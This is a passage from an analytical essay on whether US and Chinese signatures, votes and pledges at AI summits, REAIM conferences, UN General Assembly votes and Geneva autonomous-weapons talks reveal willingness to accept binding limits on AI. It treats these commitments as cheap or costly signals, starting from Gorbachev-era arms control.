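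Economic pressure is the main rival explanation for what Gorbachev did. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that the Soviet Union retreated largely because its economy could no longer support its military and its empire. A hostile but bankrupt government might also have cut its army, perhaps to recover and compete again later, so the troop cuts are weaker evidence of good intentions. The evidence from inspections is less affected, because letting American officers into Soviet bases saved no money.

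Some American officials discounted all of Gorbachev's signals. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and put policy toward Moscow on hold for several months while his administration reviewed it. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested that Gorbachev might be using his peace offensive to divide the Western alliance. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney predicted in April that Gorbachev would fail and that a more hostile leader would replace him. Cheney's objection would have applied even if every signal had been sincere, because Gorbachev could not guarantee his successor's aims.

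Arms cuts were most reassuring when they were hardest to reverse. A later Soviet leader could have replaced the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, but only over several years and probably in view of inspectors. Moving equipment out of Europe was easier to undo. Before a 1990 treaty limited conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet military moved large numbers of tanks and guns east of the Ural Mountains, where the limits would not apply. The INF Treaty also allowed either side to leave with only six months' notice. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019.

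Gorbachev's record also shows that observers should read even a good signal narrowly. While his government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors, it was violating the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet biological weapons program continued throughout his years in power. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program, and the American and British governments then confronted Moscow in private.

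## AI summits: who signed, who refused and what it cost

The treaties on germ weapons and intermediate-range missiles created legal duties, even when nobody could check whether a government obeyed them, but declarations from AI summits do not. Between February 2023 and February 2026, governments negotiated statements at four general AI summits and three conferences on military AI, and the United States also drew up its own declaration. Washington and Beijing signed some of these and stayed out of others. Signing one is cheap talk unless it causes the government trouble elsewhere, such as a quarrel with its own supporters.

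### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain held the first general AI summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. The signatories warned strongly that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but their promises were weak. They resolved to keep cooperating, identify shared risks, build their own safety policies and support a research network. They agreed to act "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches might differ. A government could therefore have signed without changing its plans, even if it intended to ignore every risk in the declaration.

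Both governments could interpret the declaration to suit what they already wanted. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. Beijing also invokes that principle to oppose American controls on chip exports.

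On the second day a smaller group discussed testing models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies as participants. The countries included the United States but not China. Six months later South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul, and the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU. China's absence from the Seoul Declaration is weak evidence of China's position, because the hosts had built the leaders' session around a group to which China had never belonged. The leaders also promised to "protect and promote democratic values", according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and that promise would have made any Chinese government uncomfortable, even one willing to cooperate.

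The statement that ministers issued in Seoul the next day, May 22, 2024, is a better test, because China sent a representative to that session. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, including the United States but again not China. The ministers wanted to work out together the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless mitigated. This came closer to a limit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but it was only a plan to discuss where a limit might go. It remains unclear why China did not sign.

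Companies made pledges in Seoul too. According to The Korea Times (2024), 16 organizations promised not to develop highly advanced, uncontrollable AI if they could not reduce the risks. Most of the large American developers signed, as did one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Many did, but Zhipu missed the deadline.

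These pledges show nothing about the US and Chinese governments beyond what they were prepared to tolerate. Beijing could easily have stopped a Chinese company from signing a foreign document, and it evidently saw no harm in this one. But even a government unwilling to limit AI would have had no reason to object, since each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable and no inspector checks its compliance.

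### The American refusal in Paris

France and India chaired the third summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. China signed the final statement, but the United States refused. This appears to be the clearest contrast between the two governments at any of the summits, and commentators have drawn broad conclusions from it.

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the needs of developing countries. Its signatories supported the UN's plans for a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. They gave safety one short paragraph, praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits and taking note of the voluntary commitments made there. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI. Its concrete projects were a platform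 for public-interest AI and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and employment.

The list of signatories suggests that the statement demanded little, because diplomats do not draft duties for states in a form that a software company can also sign. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The Élysée's version of the list has 73 numbered entries, which include the university Sciences Po, the software company Hugging Face, and Estonia twice.

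The US refusal to sign the Paris summit statement can be read as a sign that the United States was unwilling to make commitments on AI. On this reading, the statement was not binding and nearly everyone else signed it, so refusing could reveal more than signing. A government that will not make even a non-binding promise about AI is unlikely to accept a binding one. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit also made the refusal look deliberate. Reuters quoted him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and he went on to argue against restricting AI's development. A commentary in Worldcrunch concluded that the administration's worldview was a bigger problem than the statement's wording. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also looked to Vance's speech to explain the refusal.

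Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of US intentions than the refusal to sign. By dismissing AI safety there, he gave up some goodwill that a government trying only to look willing to negotiate would probably have kept. But he was also speaking to American voters and technology companies, many of whom liked what they heard.

Washington reportedly objected to parts of the Paris statement that had nothing to do with limits on AI. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that identified the language on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI as the obstacle. The signatories also endorsed gender equality and the UN's development goals. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and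 begun to close the federal government's diversity programs, so signing would have embarrassed him with his supporters.

If that is right, a Trump administration that was eager for a binding limit would probably have refused too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of willing administrations and 95% of unwilling ones would have refused to sign the statement, given Trump's domestic politics. An observer who began with a 30% estimate that the United States was willing would lower it to 29% after the refusal.

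Britain also refused to sign, which supports the reply. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and neglected the harder questions of national security. PYMNTS reported that Britain also objected to wording it had been unable to change. Tasioulas suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington as well. But Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, and nobody took its refusal as proof that it opposed AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Both people who wanted more than the statement offered and people who wanted less had grounds to reject it.

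Signing required no concessions from China. It did not have to test models, admit inspectors or share information, and the footnote excluded its armed forces. Several of the statement's themes, such as a larger role for the UN and help for poorer countries, were already Chinese policy. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security and to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Once it was clear that the Americans would refuse, signing also let China look like the more responsible power. China would have signed whether or not it was willing to cooperate, so the signature should barely change an observer's estimate of that willingness.

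The reply is the stronger argument on the signatures. Vance's speech still counts against the United States because it showed that the administration disliked restrictions on AI in early 2025. It showed less about whether Washington would keep to a limit that bound China equally, since nobody in Paris had proposed one. Vance was mainly concerned with European regulation. He did promise to stop "authoritarian regimes" from using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services (transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*), which suggested little interest in a deal with Beijing. Yet nineteen months later the same administration agreed to set up the incident channel with China.

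### New Delhi

The declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, shows what kind of statement the Trump administration was willing to sign. When India released it, 88 countries and organizations had adopted it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

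Almost every initiative in the New Delhi Declaration is labelled "voluntary", and the signatories did not promise to join most of them. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful applications and a network of scientific institutions. They recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", although many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park just over two years earlier.

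Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, made clear that the endorsement did not signal a change in the US position. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI kept up an atmosphere of fear, and he advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic", although the declaration his own government endorsed fits that description rather well.

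Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The endorsement shows that the Trump administration had no fixed rule against multilateral statements on AI. The New Delhi Declaration omits the Paris statement's language on gender equality and sustainable development and its support for UN bodies, which fits the view that the US refused to sign in Paris because of such passages. But the drafters also removed the little that the Paris statement said about safety. A wish to avoid safety commitments would therefore explain both decisions equally well, and the decisions alone don't show which explanation is right.

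Washington also had a commercial reason to please India, the host. In the same speech, Kratsios promoted exports of American AI and announced loans, technical volunteers and other help for countries that buy it. For a government trying to sell data centers and models to India, signing was a sensible courtesy that required no concessions. China had even less reason to hesitate, because the declaration's emphasis on sharing AI with developing countries resembled China's own diplomacy.

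### The summits on military AI

A separate series of conferences deals with Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These conferences matter more for judging the two governments, because limits on military AI would affect something both value highly.

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Participants agreed on a "call to action" whose 25 points, Courthouse News reported, included a pledge to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use AI. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) contains 57 names, including the United States and China, though some later press reports wrongly say that China stayed out. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) describes its purpose as putting responsible use higher on the political agenda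 and announces a commission to study the subject. Critics quoted in Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* objected that the call had no legal force and did not deal with AI-guided drones.

During the same conference the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2023, 45 countries had joined, the South China Morning Post reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. The declaration then had ten measures, including legal reviews of weapons, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. China never joined. In The Hague it had recommended working through the UN instead.

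The contrast is useful because China considered both documents in the same city in the same week, and accepted the Dutch one but not the American one. The sponsor probably mattered, since Beijing had little wish to endorse military rules written in Washington. But the American declaration was also more specific, so China may have disliked its contents too.

The United States also gave up little by sponsoring the Political Declaration. The Pentagon's own policy, updated in January 2023, already required legal reviews, testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons. Inviting other countries to adopt these practices may be a good way to spread them, but it gives a rival no evidence that Washington would accept a restriction it did not want.

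South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 supporters for the resulting "blueprint for action", which covers compliance with international law, human accountability, reliable systems and appropriate human involvement. The United States endorsed it. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion but declined to support the document.

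Two features of the blueprint might explain China's refusal. Officials told Reuters that it was more "action-oriented" than the 2023 call, according to Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. It also included a promise to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, the focus of GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The nuclear passage is a doubtful explanation, because Xi Jinping agreed to a similar principle with Biden only two months later. China may have been willing to state this principle with the United States as an equal, but not in a document that American allies had drafted.

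By the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the US nor China would sign the declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

The "pathways to action" agreed in A Coruña came closer to practical measures than the two earlier REAIM texts. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action* invites governments to keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, explore visits to one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Visits could have given a rival some information if governments had been obliged to allow them. But the document qualifies its proposals with phrases such as "where feasible"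 and "consistent with national security". It also leaves out the most demanding advice of the commission created in 2023. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the commission had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

Britain, France and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and all signed, so the document did not ask too much of every serious military power. The American and Chinese refusals need another explanation. Delegates told Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant. RSIS points in particular to the dispute over Greenland. The Trump administration had also been withdrawing from international organizations. China had stayed out of the previous document and had no obvious reason to join this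 one once the Americans were out as well. Both refusals are consistent with unwillingness to restrict military AI, but also with these other motives.

### What the signatures follow

| Text | Date | US president | United States | China | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | Feb 2023 | Biden | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Biden | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU |
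| Political Declaration | Nov 2023 | Biden | Yes (sponsor) | No | 45 |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Biden | Yes | No (outside the leaders' group) | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Biden | Yes | No | 27 countries and the EU |
| REAIM, Seoul | Sept 2024 | Biden | Yes | No | 61 |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | Trump | No | Yes | 61 countries and blocs |
| REAIM, A Coruña | Feb 2026 | Trump | No | No | 45 |
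| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | Trump | Yes | Yes | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

*The dates are those of the summits. For the Political Declaration, the date and total refer to November 2023. For Bletchley, the total excludes New Zealand, which joined in October 2024.*

The United States supported seven of the nine texts and China four, but these counts mean very little. The United States wrote one of the nine, and its close allies hosted most of the others, so it had more chances to sign a text it liked. More importantly, neither government signed a text that required it to change anything. No signatory had to stop a project, open a laboratory or report to an outside body.

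Both governments have also dropped positions they had signed up to, which helps show whether signing constrained them. At Bletchley Park the United States resolved to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on the risks of the most advanced AI. Fifteen months later Vance said in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety. China supported the 2023 call to action on military AI but neither of the two documents that built on it, while the United States supported the first two of these three texts but not the third. Some campaigners and commentators complained, but no court, legislature or ally imposed a noticeable penalty on either government. Any audience costs of signing were too small to hold the two governments to their positions.

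American positions depend heavily on who is president. The United States supported all six texts under Biden and has supported one of three under Trump. A rival deciding whether to trust an American promise would care more about this than any single refusal, because it shows how quickly a change of administration can undo a commitment that was easy to make. Content seems to have made the difference among the three Trump-era texts, since the administration signed the only one that made no demands on governments and contained no language it found objectionable.

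The content of the texts fits China's choices better than the identity of the host does. China signed in Britain, the Netherlands and France, all members of NATO, and in India, with which it has a long border dispute, but declined in Spain and twice in South Korea. It signed broad statements of principle and stayed out of texts that went further into thresholds, testing or military practice. An unwilling government would do this if it wanted a good reputation without giving anything up, but a willing government might do the same if it distrusted detailed rules drafted by the United States and its allies. It is not possible to tell which explanation is right from only nine cases, in which the more detailed texts usually came from American allies.

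Since Trump returned to office, the US and Chinese governments have behaved more alike than the argument over Paris suggests. Of three summit texts, they differed only on the one from Paris. Both declined to endorse the relatively practical text in A Coruña, and two weeks later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which required nothing of them.

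## United Nations resolutions and votes on AI

At the first conference on military AI, in 2023, China recommended that governments deal with the subject through the United Nations. The UN General Assembly has since adopted resolutions on AI for development, autonomous weapons, military AI in general and AI in nuclear command. The United States and China have had to respond to the same wording, often on the same day. When the Assembly holds a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each of the 193 members voted.

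### What a vote commits a government to

Voting for a General Assembly resolution does not legally oblige a government to follow it. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations to states, and the Assembly's binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the bodies the Assembly creates. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, noted in its account of a climate resolution in May 2026 that no Assembly resolution is binding. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

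Many resolutions pass by consensus, meaning the Assembly's president proposes to adopt the text and nobody objects. SecurityWeek's *UN Adopts Resolution Backing Efforts to Ensure Artificial Intelligence is Safe* concluded that the first AI resolution, which passed this way, had the support of all 193 members. This is a generous reading, since a government that dislikes a text may keep quiet to avoid standing alone against it. Any member can instead ask for a recorded vote, in which each government votes yes, votes no, abstains or stays away. Co-sponsoring a text reveals a little more than silence because a government has to add its name, but the government gives up almost nothing either way.

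The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. The totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the drafting of the first AI resolution, 78/265, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on March 21, 2024. It covers only civilian AI. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, highlights the resolution's support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, human rights and sustainable development. The Assembly also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate within human rights law, but left each state to decide which systems those are. China was one of the resolution's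 123 co-sponsors.

On July 1 the Assembly adopted a Chinese text, also without a vote. Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages countries to help developing states build their own AI skills and infrastructure. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported more than 140 sponsors. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States was one of them, but described the resolution as largely symbolic and part of a tug of war between the United States and China. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked Washington for its positive role.

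Each government co-sponsored wording that conflicted with its own policy. China co-sponsored the call to stop using AI that violates human rights, although Human Rights Watch and others had documented Chinese police using such systems to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The United States co-sponsored a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI while it was blocking sales of its best AI chips to China. Neither changed its policy as a result or suffered a noticeable penalty for the contradiction, so a government that had no intention of following the texts could have co-sponsored them as easily as one that did.

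The United States and China supported each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, evidently because each thought that opposing the other's text would do more harm to its diplomatic interests than backing it. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the Assembly, and both governments wanted their goodwill. The US calculation changed after Trump returned to office.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

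On August 26, 2025, the Assembly created two AI bodies, again without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes their purpose as promoting sustainable development and narrowing digital divides. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts with three-year terms. Minkara explains on the website of the UN's Washington office that they are to publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to regulate AI. Neither body can make rules for states or inspect laboratories.

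The Trump administration did not force a vote on the resolution, but it soon stated its opposition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who later led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. When the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the panel came before the Assembly on February 12, 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

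The Assembly approved the nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favor.

This vote is easier to interpret than the American refusal to sign the Paris summit statement a year earlier. The administration had objections to the Paris statement's language on diversity and the environment, but the Assembly was voting on a list of names. At the same meeting, the United States raised no objection when the Assembly appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the UN system. The administration specifically opposed a UN role in AI, strongly enough to call a vote it was bound to lose.

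That opposition is weaker evidence of the administration's position on limits on AI. The panel restricts nobody, so the administration could reject it as a waste of money or a threat to American influence and still be ready to negotiate a limit directly with Beijing. The vote does suggest that the administration was not trying hard to look cooperative, because an unwilling government that cared about appearances would have stayed silent and let the experts write their reports.

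China supported the panel, and its representative asked the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Support was an easy choice for Beijing because the panel has no power to investigate Chinese companies or the Chinese military. China's request concerned access to AI rather than its dangers. The request may reflect China's sincere values, and it appeals to the developing countries whose votes Beijing seeks, but neither motive is much evidence of whether China would comply with a binding limit.

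The first Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, was also a poor test of either government's intentions. Delegates could attend and repeat their usual positions without agreeing to anything. Staying away would mainly have confirmed that a government disliked the UN's involvement.

### The votes on weapons

Since 2023 the First Committee has dealt with three kinds of military AI, and by December 2025 the full General Assembly had voted on all three. The votes on these and on the scientific panel were as follows.

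| Subject | Date | Yes | No | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Dec 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | No | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | Dec 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command | Dec 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | No | Abstained |
| Members of the scientific panel | Feb 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the December totals and lists the countries that opposed each text or abstained. China is on neither list for the text on military AI. It voted on the other two texts that day, so it evidently voted yes on this one.

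Autonomous weapons, as commonly defined, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Austria and a group of other countries have sponsored a resolution on them every year since 2023. Votes in favor rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Under Biden, the United States voted yes both years. In 2025 it voted no, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The 2025 text encouraged further talks and included a request for the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. China abstained on the first resolution in 2023 and again in 2025.

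The resolution on military AI required even less. It arranged informal discussions in Geneva in 2026, which Klare (2025) describes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* as a three-day exchange of views. Klare notes that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The American delegation explained its change of position by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Three days of discussion would not create such a regime, so the administration was objecting to where the talks might lead.

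The United States' fear of centralized control fits both sets of votes better than its complaint about the UN's mandate. The complaint cannot explain the American votes against three resolutions on peace and security, because less than three months later, in February 2026, the United States told the UN to return to its core missions, including peace and security. Klare links the fear of centralized control to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to technology executives' complaints that even mild international controls would hold them back.

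The resolution on nuclear command, number 80/23, went further than the other two. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged states with nuclear weapons to publish national policies saying so (Mennesson and Harjani 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*) and put the subject on its agenda for 2026. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

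### Reading a "no" and an abstention

A "no" vote or an abstention, like a refusal to sign a summit declaration, can reveal more than a "yes" vote, depending on who else refused and why.

None of the nine nuclear-armed countries supported the text on nuclear command. The vote therefore separates nuclear powers from most other countries, but we cannot infer from it which nuclear powers would keep a limit, because any that were willing to do so voted no or abstained like the rest. Each also faced little consequence for refusing because the others refused too.

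Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France objected to the wording of the UN text because it ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems. Besides carrying launch orders, those systems detect missiles, pass on messages and help officers plan. A government could want AI for such tasks while insisting that a person decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision, and a government that meant to honor their statement could still have opposed the broader UN text.

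The governments may also have given the most respectable reason available. An explanation of vote is itself cheap talk, and a state that wanted to keep every option open would be unlikely to say so. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition that the nuclear powers took the resolution seriously, because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. If they had seen the demand for human control as empty, voting for it would have been the easiest way to look responsible.

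According to Mennesson and Harjani, China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those the other nuclear powers gave for their votes. Washington and Beijing therefore had much the same objection but voted differently. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries, many of which supported the resolution, and an abstention offends them less than a "no". The Trump administration has been less concerned about offending them. The two votes are better evidence that the countries differ in diplomatic style than that they differ in willingness to accept limits.

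The United States was more isolated in its vote on military AI in general. Britain and France, which had joined it in opposing the nuclear text, are not listed as voting against this one or abstaining. Only Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted with the United States. The administration was willing to join this group to oppose a meeting, which is fairly strong evidence that it did not want the UN to start work on military AI. But voters and companies at home who dislike regulation may have approved, which would have reduced the political damage.

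Alliances and precedent also affect other countries' votes. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic opposed the nuclear resolution although they had no nuclear weapons or command systems to protect, so their relations with larger powers are a more likely explanation. Russia argued that the Assembly should not discuss the question before the nuclear powers had talked among themselves. A government that agreed with the whole text might still have refused to set that precedent.

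A country's vote can also depend on who wrote the text. In the same session, the Assembly called for work on a treaty against placing weapons in space, based on a draft by China and Russia. In the First Committee, China voted in favor and the United States and nearly all its allies voted against, according to the United Nations record. So China can support a binding treaty, at least when it has helped write it. A country reveals little about its intentions by proposing the version that suits its own forces, and the same is true of proposals to freeze or cap AI.

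### What the separate paragraphs show

Before the First Committee voted on the autonomous weapons resolution as a whole in November 2025, it held separate votes on 11 paragraphs. Those votes show members' positions in more detail than the final result does.

The United States supported seven of the 11 paragraphs and opposed four. Six of the seven were in the preamble, which sets out background and concerns. Of the three operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's requests and decisions, it supported one and opposed two. This pattern is consistent with a government that accepts the description of the problem but objects to most of the proposed response. Washington also disliked less of the text than its final "no" vote suggests.

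China abstained on all 11 paragraphs and on the resolution as a whole. The paragraphs differed considerably in content, so China probably did not have the same opinion of each. It may have objected to the exercise in general, perhaps because it wanted the work to stay in Geneva, where negotiators were already discussing autonomous weapons. Its abstentions give a rival almost no information about which restrictions it might accept, whereas the American votes were less favorable to the text but more informative.

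At the 2023 summit in The Hague, China joined a call to keep humans responsible and accountable for military decisions, and it regularly calls for the UN to lead on AI. Yet in 2025 it abstained on both the UN texts that dealt most directly with human control of weapons, and supported the one that set up a general discussion. This pattern is consistent with its choices at the summits. The abstentions do not prove that China's statements on human control are insincere, because it may have had real objections to the wording, but it did twice pass up the chance to endorse the principle in the forum it recommends.

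US votes have matched US statements more closely since Trump returned to office. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in speeches, and American diplomats voted accordingly. This consistency makes the stated position more believable, but that position concerns only the UN. US votes under Biden for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons restrained the next administration no more than the summit texts did.

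### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The negotiations in Geneva address the question of a binding limit more directly than anything in New York. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The members gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to decide what an agreement might contain, and left open whether it would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a result.

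Both governments have tried to limit which autonomous weapons the rules would cover. The United States and China were among a few countries that insisted in 2025 on defining these weapons as "lethal", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Most of the others wanted to drop the word because a machine that only injures people or destroys objects might otherwise escape the rules. The United States was initially open to a compromise that would have clarified this point. It also argued that human judgment and control are useful ways to comply with the laws of war but that existing law does not require them.

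Arguments over definitions can be more revealing than votes because they concern which weapons a government would have to give up. They are still imperfect evidence, because a military that intends to obey an agreement has good reason to want precise, narrow wording, and so does one that wants a loophole. The United States and China were not among the 42 countries that said in September 2025 that they were ready to move toward negotiating an agreement.

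On September 5, 2026, 128 countries at the talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling. In New York that autumn, 163 states supported the latest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with 156 in the First Committee's 2025 vote.

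The convention's members met again in Geneva in November 2026. Supporters of regulation wanted a commitment to legally binding rules within a short time, but they got an agreement to hold talks that aim to regulate the weapons by 2028. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported the agreement and named Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be binding.

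This is the clearest evidence from the UN that the United States is unwilling to accept a binding limit, at least on autonomous weapons. The dispute was over whether limits would be legally binding, so objections to diversity language or to the General Assembly cannot explain it. US policy on these weapons has also changed less between presidents than US votes have. The Biden administration opposed a new treaty too, and proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. A government that refuses to restrict its weapons might still agree to restrict the training of the most powerful AI models, particularly if it thought those models threatened its own country.

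The November outcome is weaker evidence about China's position, because where decisions require consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while others block it and take the blame. China has said that it favors banning some fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. As long as the United States and Russia oppose binding rules, China does not have to show whether it would accept a broader ban.

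## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders also made promises to each other while the talks in Geneva and New York continued without producing a binding rule. In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, an American official announced a broader understanding on military AI. Both pledges look like cheap talk because neither has legal force or provides for inspections, but the circumstances in which a government makes such a pledge can still be informative.

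### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Each government published its own account of the Lima meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the American version and "stressed" it in the Chinese one. Diplomats almost certainly agreed on the phrase beforehand.

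The White House added that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout left out both points, but a few hours later the ministry published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included them in nearly the same words as the American readout.

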